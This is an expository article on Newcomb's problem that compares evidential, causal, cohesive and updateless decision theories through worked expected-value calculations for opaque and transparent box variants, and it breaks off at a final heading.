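# Judging plans from before one's behaviour is predicted: decision rules and Newcomb's problem

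## Newcomb's problem and the two standard theories of choice

Decision theory studies how someone should choose, given what she believes and wants. Most of its rules compare the acts open to a person at the moment of choice. A smaller family, called ex ante rules, compares plans. A plan is a function that assigns an act to each thing the person might learn before acting. Ex ante rules prescribe the act in the plan that looks best from a standpoint before anyone predicted what the person would do. That act may no longer look best when the time comes to perform it. Newcomb's problem shows the difference between the two kinds of rule most plainly, and the usual answers to it come from two theories that compare acts.

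### The problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Nozick returned to it in 1974 and 1993 (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008, *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*).

Two boxes are in front of you. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor with an excellent record has already predicted your choice. He put the million in the opaque box if he predicted that you would one-box, and left it empty if he predicted that you would two-box. You know all of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* lays out the payoffs as follows.

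| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| You one-box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You two-box | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing pays $1,000 more in either column, which is the basis of the dominance argument for taking both boxes. But the predictor is rarely wrong, so most people who take both boxes find the opaque one empty.

Both answers have had many supporters from the start. In 1974 Gardner, in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, gave his *Scientific American* column over to Nozick, who had read the letters responding to an earlier column on the puzzle. Of the first 148 readers who tried to resolve it, 89 would take only the opaque box and 37 would take both. Another 13 thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent, five proposed some way of cheating, and four argued that such a predictor could not exist. People who write to a magazine about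 a paradox are hardly a random sample, so the ratio means little.

### A predictor without magic

The problem doesn't require the predictor to see the future. Nozick suggested imagining a graduate student from another planet who is testing a theory of human psychology and measures the state of your brain before predicting. He also stipulated that the opaque box stays empty if the predictor expects you to leave the choice to a random event.

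Howard Sobel devised a later version without the boxes. Barnett's *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action* quotes James Joyce's 1999 retelling of it. On a Monday, a rich psychologist who knows you very well stops you on your way to the bank and offers you a thousand-dollar bill. On Friday he predicted whether you would accept it. He paid $1,000,000 into your account that day if he thought you would refuse, and nothing if he thought you would accept. You have watched him do this with two hundred people, half of whom took the cash. Barnett reads the psychologist's record as one mistake in each hundred, an accuracy of 99 per cent.

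Refusing the bill corresponds to one-boxing and accepting it to two-boxing. The payoffs are the same as before, but the choice feels different. With two boxes, "taking only the opaque box" can sound like a way to get the million. At the bank, you can only accept a thousand dollars or turn it down, and turning it down adds nothing to a balance that has been fixed since Friday. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, values this version for that reason, and notes Sobel's own view that the classic wording causes confusions that make one-boxing look more attractive than it should.

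Joyce's text also specifies that the psychologist used only facts about the world up to Friday, not a crystal ball. He might have found a gene that settles your choice, studied your childhood closely, or used your responses to Rorschach tests. His deposits match people's choices because something about you, already in place on Friday, shaped both his prediction and what you do on Monday. Your choice is therefore evidence of what he did but has no effect on it.

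Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, pointed out that the prediction could come before, during or after the choice, provided the choice has no influence on it. Nobody even has to form a belief about you. It is enough that the million depends on some process whose outcome could warrant a prediction, and Lewis's favourite example is a replica of you, placed in a replica of your situation. Another person in the same position is a cruder replica. Lewis therefore argued that the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two separated people each do better by betraying the other although both would do better if neither betrayed than if both did, is a pair of Newcomb problems side by side.

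The predictor's accuracy, *p*, is the probability that he predicts correctly, which is the same whichever plan you have. In the standard problem you learn nothing between the prediction and the choice, so you have only two plans to consider, one-boxing and two-boxing.

### Credence, utility and expected utility

Both standard theories describe an agent by her credences and utilities, which Meacham (2010) defines in *Binding and Its Consequences*. A credence is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how confident the agent is that some possibility is true, and her credences obey the laws of probability. A utility is a number that measures how much she values a possibility's coming about. The calculations below treat each dollar as one unit of utility, however rich the agent already is.

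An act's expected utility is an average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by how probable it is if she performs the act. The words "if she performs the act" matter a good deal. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort if he is going to pass the exam, and wasted effort if he is going to fail, so he had better not study. His mistake is to treat passing as equally probable either way, when studying makes it more probable. The weights have to vary with the act. In Meacham's notation:

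EU(a) = Σ cr(w : a) × u(w)

The sum is over every possibility *w*, *u* is utility, and "cr(w : a)" is a placeholder for the credence that *w* comes about if the agent does *a*. In Meacham's presentation, evidential and causal decision theory differ only in how they fill in this placeholder.

### Evidential decision theory

Evidential decision theory (EDT), which goes back to Richard Jeffrey, uses ordinary conditional probability. The weight on an outcome *o* is the agent's credence in *o* on the supposition that she in fact performs the act:

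EU(a) = Σ cr(o | a) × u(o), where cr(o | a) = cr(o & a) / cr(a)

The definition works only if she gives some credence to performing the act, since otherwise the denominator is zero. According to EDT, the right act is the one with the highest expected utility calculated this way. This is the act she would be most glad to learn she was going to perform.

In Newcomb's problem, suppose that you one-box. Then the predictor was right with probability *p*, and the million is there. Suppose instead that you two-box. Then he was right with probability *p*, which leaves you with $1,000, and wrong with probability 1 − *p*, which gives you $1,001,000. So:

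EU(one-box) = *p* × 1,000,000

EU(two-box) = *p* × 1,000 + (1 − *p*) × 1,001,000 = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000 × *p*

The two are equal when 2,000,000 × *p* = 1,001,000, that is, when *p* = 0.5005. Above that figure a follower of EDT one-boxes.

| Accuracy *p* | EDT value of one-boxing | EDT value of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.5005 | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 0.6 | $600,000 | $401,000 |
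| 0.99 | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

A predictor very slightly more accurate than a coin toss meets the threshold, so details such as brain scans and near-perfect records only make the story more vivid.

Lewis gave the threshold in a more general form. A predictor may be better at spotting people who take the thousand than people who decline it, so he averaged the agent's estimates of the two accuracies. One-boxing has the higher evidential value exactly when this average is greater than (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. If value is proportional to money, *r* is 0.001 and the threshold is 0.5005. If a first thousand matters more to you than a thousand added to a fortune, *r* is somewhat larger, so the threshold is higher. Even at *r* = 0.1, an extreme case, the threshold is only 0.55.

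### Causal decision theory

The conditional probability of one event given another can be high even if the second does not influence the first. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, you have some reason to expect heads on the next toss, though the first toss does not affect the second. Nozick gave a more troubling example, which he repeated in Gardner's column. A man does not know which of two people was his father. One of them died young of a hereditary disease and carried, along with it, a heritable leaning towards scholarship. The son would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but choosing scholarship would be a sign that he has the fatal gene. Nozick thought it "perfectly wild" to choose baseball for that reason, because the choice cannot alter who the father was. But he cautioned that a clear case that resembles a hard one does not settle the hard one, since whatever makes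 one clear and the other hard may also be a reason to decide them differently.

Causal decision theory (CDT) builds influence into the weights. It has several formulations. In the one Lewis published in 1981, the agent divides her credence among what he called dependency hypotheses. Each is a complete account of how the things she cares about do and do not depend causally on her present acts. She then works out what the act would be worth under each hypothesis *K* and averages:

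EU(a) = Σ cr(K) × u(K & a)

The credence in *K* is unconditional. It is the same whichever act she considers, because her act has no influence on which hypothesis is true.

Two hypotheses matter in Newcomb's problem. Either the million is in the box or the box is empty, and your choice can't change which is true. Let *q* be your credence that the million is in the box.

EU(one-box) = *q* × 1,000,000

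EU(two-box) = *q* × 1,001,000 + (1 − *q*) × 1,000 = *q* × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Two-boxing is exactly $1,000 ahead for every value of *q*. The comparison does not depend on the accuracy *p*, so a better predictor makes no difference to the choice. Lewis, a two-boxer, said he would take the thousand however reliable the predictive process might be.

Other formulations reach the same verdict on Newcomb's problem. In a 1972 letter to Lewis, Robert Stalnaker proposed that the weights should be probabilities of statements such as "if I were to take one box, the prediction would have been one-boxing". Since the act does not affect the prediction, that statement is just as probable as a prediction of one-boxing. Brian Skyrms separated the factors an agent can influence from those she cannot, and averaged over the latter with unconditional credences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,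 these versions make equivalent recommendations when a case meets their background assumptions.

The disagreement between EDT and CDT is narrow. Suppose the predictor's accuracy is 0.99 and the agent is almost certain that she will two-box. Her credence that the million is there is then about 0.01, so both theories assign two-boxing a value of about $11,000. They differ only in the value they assign to one-boxing, the act she is not going to perform. EDT assigns it $990,000, because one-boxing would be strong evidence that the box is full. CDT assigns it about $10,000, because the box is very probably empty and leaving the thousand behind would not fill it.

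### Wanting to be someone who will one-box

Both calculations begin at the moment of choice, when the prediction has already been made. On Friday morning, before the psychologist makes his prediction, everyone, two-boxers included, would rather be a person who will refuse the bill on Monday, because he is then likely to pay in the million. Defenders of CDT can accept this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a position on which it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box beforehand, although one-boxing itself remains irrational. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, calls it uncontroversial that anyone who could commit herself to one-boxing before the prediction should do so. But many people also take what they would have wanted on Friday as a reason for what to do on Monday, and neither theory allows for such a reason. Under CDT it doesn't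 count in favour of refusing the bill, because refusing on Monday cannot change what was paid in. EDT does favour refusing, but because the refusal is evidence that the million is in the account.

Schwarz noticed this while teaching the problem to undergraduates. The class split, but most of the one-boxers did not follow EDT's reasoning. They argued that committing to one-boxing would make it likely that the million was in the box. Many of them agreed "after some back and forth" that the same argument supports one-boxing even when both boxes are transparent. A follower of EDT takes both boxes in that case, because once you can see the million, your credence that it is there is already 1 and your choice gives you no further evidence about it. This is one teacher's impression of one class, without figures, and the students may partly have been deferring to their teacher.

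Some of the readers whose letters Nozick went through also considered when the prediction was made, but they used a different cutoff. They would do their best to settle on one box if the predictor made his prediction after they began considering the problem, so that he could take their resolve into account, and would take both boxes if he had made it before then.

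## Valuing a plan from before the prediction

Someone who asks on Monday what she would have wanted on Friday is comparing whole plans rather than single acts. To compare them numerically, she needs a formula for the value of a plan. In most decisions, this formula leads to the same choices as the ordinary act-by-act calculation. The two can lead to different choices when a predictor reacts to the plan, as in a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes.

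### What a plan is

A plan *π* is a function that assigns an act *π*(*o*) to each observation *o* the agent might make before she acts. An agent with two acts and two possible observations has four plans. In general, there are *m*ⁿ plans for *m* acts and *n* observations, since she can pick the act for each observation separately. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, call such a function a policy.

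A plan specifies an action for every possible observation, including those the agent never makes. Even the unused actions matter when there is a predictor, because the predictor can react to what the agent would have done if it had made a different observation.

Some definitions are wider. Meacham's "comprehensive strategy" maps every decision problem to one of the acts available in it, where a decision problem consists of the agent's current credences, her utilities and her available acts. An agent who sees a full box has different credences from one who sees an empty box, so they face different decision problems and the strategy can assign them different acts. Schwarz, who is interested in sequences of choices, defines a plan as a proposition that specifies an act for each choice point. When there is only one choice, after one observation, all these definitions are equivalent.

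The plans here are deterministic, but they can still represent an agent who randomises. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) note in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* that one can model such an agent as observing a source of randomness, such as a coin toss, before she acts. Her plan then assigns an act to each result of the toss, as it does to anything else she might observe.

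### The value of a plan

The ex ante value of a plan is its expected utility at the evaluation point, the state of information from which the agent compares plans:

V(π) = Σ cr₀(w : π) × u(w)

Here cr₀ is the agent's credence function at the evaluation point, and the other symbols are as before. This is a simplified version of Meacham's formula, which also uses the utilities the agent had at the outset. In the cases below, her utilities never change.

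A plan's expected utility has the same form as an act's, but uses the agent's earlier credences instead of her current ones. What she learns still affects what she does, because it determines which entry of the plan applies, but it doesn't change the weights in the sum.

The colon is the same placeholder as before and can be read evidentially or causally. For the problems in this section, the two readings give the same figures if the evaluation point is early enough for the plan to influence the prediction, because adopting a plan then would both affect what the predictor does and provide evidence about it. The calculations can therefore use ordinary conditional probabilities, Pr(*w* | *π*).

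In the standard problem, with its opaque box, each plan has the value that EDT assigns to the corresponding act. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) calculate that if the predictor is right 75 per cent of the time, one-boxing is worth $750,000 and two-boxing $251,000.

They also describe a mechanism that would produce this accuracy. The predictor tosses a coin. On heads he fills the box or leaves it empty at random, and on tails he runs a simulation of the agent and fills the box if the simulation one-boxes. Suppose that the agent herself randomises, and one-boxes with probability *x*. The box is then full with probability 0.25 + 0.5*x*. Cooper and colleagues call a rule of this kind, which takes the agent's policy to the behaviour of something that depends on it, a dependence function. The value of her policy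 is:

V(x) = (0.25 + 0.5x) × 1,000,000 + (1 − x) × 1,000 = 251,000 + 499,000x

The plan's expected value rises steadily with *x*, so she does best to one-box for certain. Each percentage point she adds to the probability of two-boxing gains her $10 on average from the transparent box but loses her $5,000 on average from the opaque one.

### When comparing plans adds nothing

Suppose there is no predictor and both boxes are transparent. Someone tosses a fair coin and puts $1,000,000 in the second box only if the coin lands heads. You look at the boxes, then take either the second box alone or both. Your plan must include a choice for when you see the million and a choice for when you see the second box empty. The plan (one, two) is to take one box in the first case and two in the second, and the other plans are written the same way.

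| Plan | Heads: you see the million | Tails: you see an empty box | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (one, one) | $1,000,000 | $0 | $500,000 |
| (one, two) | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $500,500 |
| (two, one) | $1,001,000 | $0 | $500,500 |
| (two, two) | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $501,000 |

Changing either entry from one box to two adds $500, whatever the other entry is. You would therefore arrive at (two, two) whether you settled the entries one at a time or waited to decide until you had looked.

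The general argument starts by grouping the worlds according to what the agent observes in them:

V(π) = Σₒ Pr(o | π) × Σ_w Pr(w | o, π) × u(w)

The outer sum is over observations and the inner one is over worlds. This uses only the probability calculus, and it holds for any plan in any problem. We now add two assumptions.

1. The plan makes no difference to how probable each observation is, so Pr(*o* | *π*) is simply Pr(*o*).
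2. Once the agent has observed *o*, what happens depends on the act she then performs, *π*(*o*), and not on what her plan assigns to other observations.

By the second assumption, the inner sum is the expected utility of the act *π*(*o*) for someone who has just observed *o*. Call it EU(*π*(*o*) | *o*). By the first, its weight is the same for every plan. So:

V(π) = Σₒ Pr(o) × EU(π(o) | o)

The sum has one term for each observation, and each entry of the plan appears in only one term. The agent therefore maximises the total by maximising each term, which means assigning to each observation the act that is best after it. Conversely, if a plan assigns a worse act to an observation with a probability above zero, substituting the better act raises that term without changing the others, so the original plan was not the best. Observations with probability zero add nothing to the sum, so any act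 will do for them.

The second assumption can fail even when the first holds. Suppose a predictor tosses a coin, tells you how it landed, and puts the million in an opaque box if he expects you to one-box after heads. Your plan doesn't affect the coin, but your winnings after tails depend partly on what you would have done after heads. The tails term therefore contains both entries, so you can't settle them separately.

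Most everyday decisions satisfy both assumptions. For example, planning to carry an umbrella when you see clouds has no effect on the clouds. Soares and Fallenstein therefore say that choosing a policy is often equivalent to choosing an act after observing. They add that someone who chooses among policies can always match the behaviour of someone who waits and chooses the best act, because "do whatever is best after each observation" is itself a policy. The best plan is therefore worth at least as much, from the evaluation point, as the plan of deciding as one goes.

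The argument also requires the agent to have a single credence function and to maximise expected utility. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2007) considers agents who have a set of probability functions and minimise their worst expected loss across the set. For them, the rule that is best in advance may not be best after the observation, even without a predictor. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (2014) gives an example where such an agent guesses the value of a quantity and loses one unit if she is wrong. In advance, her best rule is to guess 1 whatever she observes, with an expected loss of one third. But she already knows that she will change her mind about the best rule once she has observed something.

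*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* proves that if a set of probability functions meets a certain condition, some decision rule is best both before and after an observation. If every observation also has positive probability under every function in the set, every rule that is best before the observation is also best after it. A set with only one member always meets the condition, and the result is then the ordinary agreement between plans and acts.

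### When the predictor reacts to the plan

Now bring the predictor back. Before you look at the two transparent boxes, he decides whether to put in the million, and his decision depends on what he expects you to do. The second assumption still holds, since once you have looked, your winnings depend only on what you take. The first does not:

V(π) = Pr(million | π) × EU(π(million) | million) + Pr(empty | π) × EU(π(empty) | empty)

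The weights now depend on the plan. An entry affects the total by determining how much you collect if you make the corresponding observation, and it may also change how likely you are to make that observation. Someone already looking at the million has only the amount to consider, but someone comparing plans beforehand also has to consider the likelihood, which may matter far more.

MacDermott and colleagues stress that an agent who compares plans instead of acts must also do so from the earlier standpoint, without conditioning on what she has since observed. Suppose you have seen the million and you compare plans, but count only the worlds in which the million is there. Every plan on which you take both boxes after seeing the million then comes out $1,000 ahead of every plan on which you take one, just as two-boxing does when you compare acts. They remark that it is hard to construct a reasonable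 problem in which comparing plans with one's present information gives a different verdict from comparing acts.

Schwarz calls a plan rationally choosable if it would be a rational choice for someone whose options were the plans themselves, and rationally implementable if an agent could rationally do what the plan assigns to each choice point. Under the two assumptions above, an expected-utility maximiser can carry out a plan that maximises ex ante value, at least at every observation with positive probability. When a predictor is involved, she may be unable to carry out such a plan.

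### The conditional version

Meacham takes the transparent problem from Gibbard and Harper, two early defenders of CDT. Different versions of the problem have different rules for filling the box, and the best plan depends on those rules.

In the conditional version, which MacDermott and colleagues use, the predictor puts the million in the second box if and only if he predicts that you would one-box on seeing it there. What you would do on seeing an empty box is of no interest to him. If your plan assigns one box to seeing the million, he predicts this with probability *p* and the million is there with probability *p*. If your plan assigns two boxes, the million is there only when he makes a mistake, with probability 1 − *p*. At an accuracy of 0.99 the four plans have these values:

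| Plan | Probability of seeing the million | Winnings if you see it | Winnings if the box is empty | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (one, one) | 0.99 | $1,000,000 | $0 | $990,000 |
| (one, two) | 0.99 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $990,010 |
| (two, one) | 0.01 | $1,001,000 | $0 | $10,010 |
| (two, two) | 0.01 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $11,000 |

The best plan is (one, two). You leave the thousand behind if you see the million, and take it if you see an empty box. MacDermott and colleagues also give $990,010 for this plan and $11,000 for taking both boxes come what may, which is how followers of both standard theories behave. (Their working for the second figure credits a two-boxer who finds the million with $1,000,000, but the total is right only if she gets $1,001,000.)

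The plan (one, two) is worth $979,010 more than (two, two). Switching to (two, two) gives you an extra $1,000 when the million is still there, which happens with probability 0.01, so it adds $10 on average. This gain is all you can see once you are in front of the full box. But switching also lowers the probability of seeing the million from 0.99 to 0.01. When it turns a full box into an empty one, you get $1,000 instead of $1,000,000, so the average loss is 0.98 × $999,000, or $979,020.

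The other entry works as it did in the coin-toss case. The predictor ignores what you would do with an empty box, so planning to two-box when you see one doesn't change the probabilities, and it adds $1,000 whenever the box is empty. This raises the expected payoff by $10 for someone who would one-box on seeing the million, and by $990 for someone who would not. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) makes the same point about the version it adopts, where an agent who finds an empty box because the predictor was wrong about her is free to take the $1,000.

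### How accurate the predictor has to be

The accuracy at which one-boxing on the million becomes the better plan is easy to find. Let *M* be the larger prize and *k* the smaller. Taking *k* from beside an empty box never does harm in the conditional version, so only two plans are in contention:

V(one, two) = pM + (1 − p)k

V(two, two) = (1 − p)(M + k) + pk = (1 − p)M + k

Setting the first above the second and subtracting *k* from both sides gives *pM* − *pk* > (1 − *p*)*M*. Moving the terms in *p* to the left gives *p*(2*M* − *k*) > *M*, and so:

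p > M / (2M − k)

With *M* at $1,000,000 and *k* at $1,000, the threshold is 1,000,000/1,999,000, or about 0.50025. The standard problem's threshold is 0.5005, about twice as far above one half. The difference comes from the predictor's mistakes. If he wrongly expects you to two-box in the standard problem, you open an empty box after passing up the thousand. In the conditional version, you see that the box is empty and take the thousand, so a plan to one-box on seeing the million loses slightly less when he is wrong.

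| Accuracy *p* | Value of (one, two) | Value of (two, two) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $500,500 | $501,000 |
| 0.50025 | about $500,750 | about $500,750 |
| 0.6 | $600,400 | $401,000 |
| 0.99 | $990,010 | $11,000 |
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

When the predictor's accuracy is 0.5, the probability of each observation no longer depends on the plan. The values are then the same as in the coin-toss case, and the best plan is again to choose the best act after each observation.

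The threshold depends only on the ratio of the prizes, *r* = *k*/*M*, and equals 1/(2 − *r*). When the smaller prize is a tenth of the larger, the predictor must be right about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent in the standard problem. When the smaller prize is half the larger, he must be right two thirds of the time. As the prizes approach equality, the threshold approaches 1.

If the predictor is perfectly accurate, (one, one) and (one, two) are both worth $1,000,000. Someone with either plan is certain to see the million, so the entry for an empty box does not affect the plan's value. Comparing plans therefore cannot settle what she should do if she does find an empty box. Any chance of error breaks the tie in favour of taking the thousand.

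### The unconditional version

In the unconditional version the predictor puts in the million only if he predicts that you will one-box whatever you see. His prediction is now about both entries of the plan. Accuracy here is the probability that he is right about whether your plan is (one, one). If it is, the million is there with probability *p*. If you have any of the other three plans, it is there with probability 1 − *p*. At 0.99:

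| Plan | Probability of seeing the million | Winnings if you see it | Winnings if the box is empty | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (one, one) | 0.99 | $1,000,000 | $0 | $990,000 |
| (one, two) | 0.01 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $10,990 |
| (two, one) | 0.01 | $1,001,000 | $0 | $10,010 |
| (two, two) | 0.01 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $11,000 |

The plan that won in the conditional version is now worth only $10,990, and the best plan is (one, one). One time in a hundred, the predictor misjudges a person who has this plan. She then finds an empty box next to $1,000, and her plan is to take the empty box and leave the money. The main dispute about ex ante rules is whether doing this can be rational.

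From the evaluation point, amending the plan to take the thousand when the other box is empty would cut the probability of the million from 0.99 to 0.01. The change would lose $980,000 in expected value and gain $990 from the thousand taken beside empty boxes.

The nearest rival to (one, one) is (two, two), which is worth (1 − *p*)*M* + *k*. Since (one, one) is worth *pM*, it is the better plan when *p* is greater than (*M* + *k*)/2*M*, which is 0.5005, as in the standard problem. A person with the plan (one, one) gets nothing when the predictor is wrong about her, just like a one-boxer with an opaque box.

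### Plans that make correct prediction impossible

In Meacham's simpler statement of the problem, the predictor puts in the million if and only if he predicts that you will one-box, with no mention of what you see. This is a problem because what you do may depend on what you see, which depends on the prediction. The table shows what happens to a predictor who tries to foresee your act. Filling the box amounts to predicting one-boxing, and leaving it empty amounts to predicting two-boxing.

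| Plan | If he fills the box | If he leaves it empty |
|---|---|---|
| (one, one) | You one-box, and he was right | You one-box, and he was wrong |
| (one, two) | You one-box, and he was right | You two-box, and he was right |
| (two, one) | You two-box, and he was wrong | You one-box, and he was wrong |
| (two, two) | You two-box, and he was wrong | You two-box, and he was right |

The predictor cannot be right about someone with the plan (two, one). Even with a perfect scan of her brain, he would learn only that, whatever he does with the box, she will do the opposite of what he predicted. The description of the case, which includes a highly accurate predictor, is therefore inconsistent if she is allowed to play. If she has the plan (one, two) instead, either prediction would come true, so the predictor's accuracy doesn't determine what he puts in the box.

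Meacham deals with both by stipulation. People whose dispositions would make correct prediction impossible may not take part, which excludes (two, one). If either prediction would come true, the predictor is "stingy" and leaves the box empty. Followers of EDT and CDT may take part, since they take both boxes whatever they see. Under these stipulations, an accurate predictor fills the box for people with the plan (one, one) and nobody else, just as in the unconditional version.

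Excluding (two, one) does not change which plan comes out best, though the exclusion looks contrived. When the predictor forecasts plans and (two, one) is included, it is the worst of the four plans in both versions at 0.99.

The difficulty also arises without boxes. Meacham needs a similar ban in a case where an infallible predictor announces, before each of your bets on a baseball game, whether you will win the bet. He excludes people who would bet on the Red Sox if told they will win the bet and on the Yankees if told they will lose it. If the Yankees are going to win the game, either announcement would lead these people to place a bet that makes it false.

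MacDermott and colleagues prefer to change what the predictor predicts. They think an accurate prediction should depend on the agent's decision rule, or plan, rather than on the act she performs. If the prediction depends on the act, and the act depends on a box whose contents depend on the prediction, the dependence is circular, and there may be no consistent set of probabilities that fits it. Even the modest claim that 99 per cent of one-boxers find the million and 99 per cent of two-boxers find an empty box is false of people with the plan (two, one). Making the prediction depend on the plan removes the circularity, because the plan comes first, followed by the prediction, what the agent sees, and her act. The conditional version fits this pattern, because "what would she do on seeing the million?" has an answer for every plan, including (two, one), and the predictor can get it right.

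## Decision rules that adopt the earlier standpoint

The formula for V(π) only ranks plans. To get a rule for someone standing in front of the boxes, we add that she should perform the act that the best plan assigns to what she has observed. We also have to fill in the placeholder "w : π" by deciding how a plan bears on a prediction. A plan might be evidence of the prediction, cause it, or have a purely logical connection with it. The rules below differ on this point but agree about most versions of Newcomb's problem. All calculations for the boxes use an accuracy of 0.99 unless stated otherwise.

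### Cohesive decision theory

Meacham builds his rule around binding, the ability to fix one's later acts irrevocably in advance. Under cohesive decision theory, an agent should do whatever she would have bound herself to do at the outset, had she been able to. The rule compares comprehensive strategies, which cover every decision problem she could face, and gives each a "cohesive expected utility":

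CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) × iu(w)

Here CS is the proposition that she acts in accordance with the strategy, *ic* is her initial credence function and *iu* gives her initial utilities. To apply the rule, she does the following:

1. She values every comprehensive strategy by this formula.
2. She picks one with the highest value.
3. She finds her present decision problem in that strategy and performs the act listed there.

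Her current credences matter only in the last step, because they are part of what defines her present decision problem.

In the evidential form of the rule, "ic(w : CS)" is the initial credence in *w* conditional on the agent's following the strategy. With an opaque box, each strategy has the value that EDT gives the corresponding act, so she one-boxes. With transparent boxes in the conditional version, the best plan is (one, two), so she leaves the thousand behind when she sees the million. Meacham confirms that an agent who follows the evidential form one-boxes when both boxes are transparent, and lists this among the rule's counterintuitive consequences.

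In the causal form, "ic(w : CS)" is roughly her initial credence that *w* would come about if she followed the strategy. The figures are the same as before if her strategy can influence the prediction. But Meacham points out that if the predictor made his prediction before she was born, a follower of CDT who could bind herself would still take both boxes, since no binding act of hers could affect the prediction. The causal form of the cohesive rule has the same problem, because using her initial credences doesn't give her strategy any influence over the prediction. If nothing about her strategy existed early enough to influence it, two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead whatever her initial credence that the box is full.

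The binding in the rule is hypothetical, so the agent need not have actually bound herself or planned anything. Meacham insists that the rule needs no willpower, foresight or past commitment, which distinguishes it from David Gauthier's and Edward McClennen's proposals, in which the agent's earlier plans and commitments matter. Someone who has never heard of Newcomb's problem can apply the cohesive rule when she reaches the boxes, just as she could apply CDT.

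Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in 2004 that a decision theory isn't flawed just because it leads to disaster for agents who cannot bind themselves. Meacham accepts that a theory shouldn't be blamed for results that no theory could avoid, but he offers cohesive decision theory as one that avoids these disasters without requiring agents to bind themselves.

EDT and CDT both work from the agent's current credences, current utilities and available acts. The cohesive rule does not, because two agents who now agree about everything may have started from different credences, and the rule may then prescribe different acts. Meacham therefore gives a second version, which averages over what the agent now thinks her initial credences might have been and uses her current utilities:

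CoEU₂(CS) = Σᵢ cr(icᵢ) × Σⱼ icᵢ(wⱼ : CS) × u(wⱼ)

Her current credences *cr* now appear in the formula, but only as weights on hypotheses about her initial credences. She may learn a lot about the box from seeing the million but nothing about those initial credences, so she still one-boxes. Meacham leaves open which of several candidates should count as her "initial" credences.

Meacham also concedes that the rule has an awkward consequence in a case with no predictor. An alcoholic likes the atmosphere of her local bar but expects that she will give in and drink if she goes. Under EDT, she should stay at home. But the rule evaluates each comprehensive strategy on the assumption that she will follow it throughout. The best one is to go and not drink, so under the rule she should go to the bar.

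### Updateless decision theory

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, started from a different question, how to design an artificial agent, and reached a similar rule. Dai models the agent as an algorithm, *S*, which takes as input a string, *X*, encoding all its memories and sensory data, and outputs a decision, *Y*. He models the world as a program that runs *S* as a subroutine.

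If *S* returns *Y* on input *X*, then every program that calls *S* with that input receives *Y*. Dai extends this to programs that contain a different subroutine that always gives the same outputs as *S*. A predictor's model of the agent could be such a subroutine. Because the model would then be logically equivalent to the agent, the agent's output determines the model's output, whether the predictor ran the model yesterday or will run it tomorrow.

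On receiving an input, the algorithm works through these steps:

1. It takes a list of programs, each of which might be the world it is in.
2. For each possible output, it estimates how probable each combination of execution histories would be if it returned that output on the input received. An execution history is everything that happens when a program runs.
3. It returns the output with the highest expected utility.

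McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the quantity in the last step as

EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

where *E* is a combination of execution histories and *M* is the probability estimate. Dai calls the source of these estimates a "mathematical intuition subroutine" and says openly that nobody knows how to build one. His rule is a design with a large component missing.

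The algorithm is called "updateless" because it never discards the worlds that its input rules out. Dai observes that discarding them is often unnecessary. If a program never calls *S* with input *X* and doesn't depend logically on the output, it contributes the same amount whichever output *S* returns, so the algorithm can ignore that program.

One of his examples shows how this can reproduce ordinary learning. An urn holds five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour drawn. The function from past draws to predictions that scores best on average gives the proportion of red among the remaining balls, which is 1/2 at the start and 4/9 after one red ball is drawn. A Bayesian who updated after each draw would give the same answers, because the draws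 don't depend on the predictions.

The result is different in another example, counterfactual mugging. The agent has $100, and a predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads he asks the agent for the $100. On tails he pays the agent $10,000, but only if he predicts that it would have paid on heads. The coin has landed heads. An agent that discards the tails branch can only lose by paying. In Dai's calculation the tails branch still counts, because it contains a predictor whose prediction depends on what *S* returns for the input "heads". With a perfect predictor, the agent's expected balance is $5,050 if it pays and $100 if it refuses. Paying is better even with a poor predictor, as long as it raises the probability of a favourable prediction by more than one percentage point, because paying costs $50 on average and a guaranteed prize on tails would be worth $5,000 on average.

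The same procedure gives one-boxing in the standard problem. Returning "one box" makes it 0.99 probable that the predictor's model also returned "one box", so "one box" has by far the higher value. In the conditional version of the transparent problem, on the input "million", returning "one box" is worth at least $990,000 and returning "two boxes" at most $11,000, whatever *S* does on the other input. On the input "empty", the predictor's decision doesn't depend on the output, so the algorithm returns "two boxes" and collects the thousand. Together, its outputs form the best plan, (one, two), although it never compared whole plans.

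### From one output to the whole mapping

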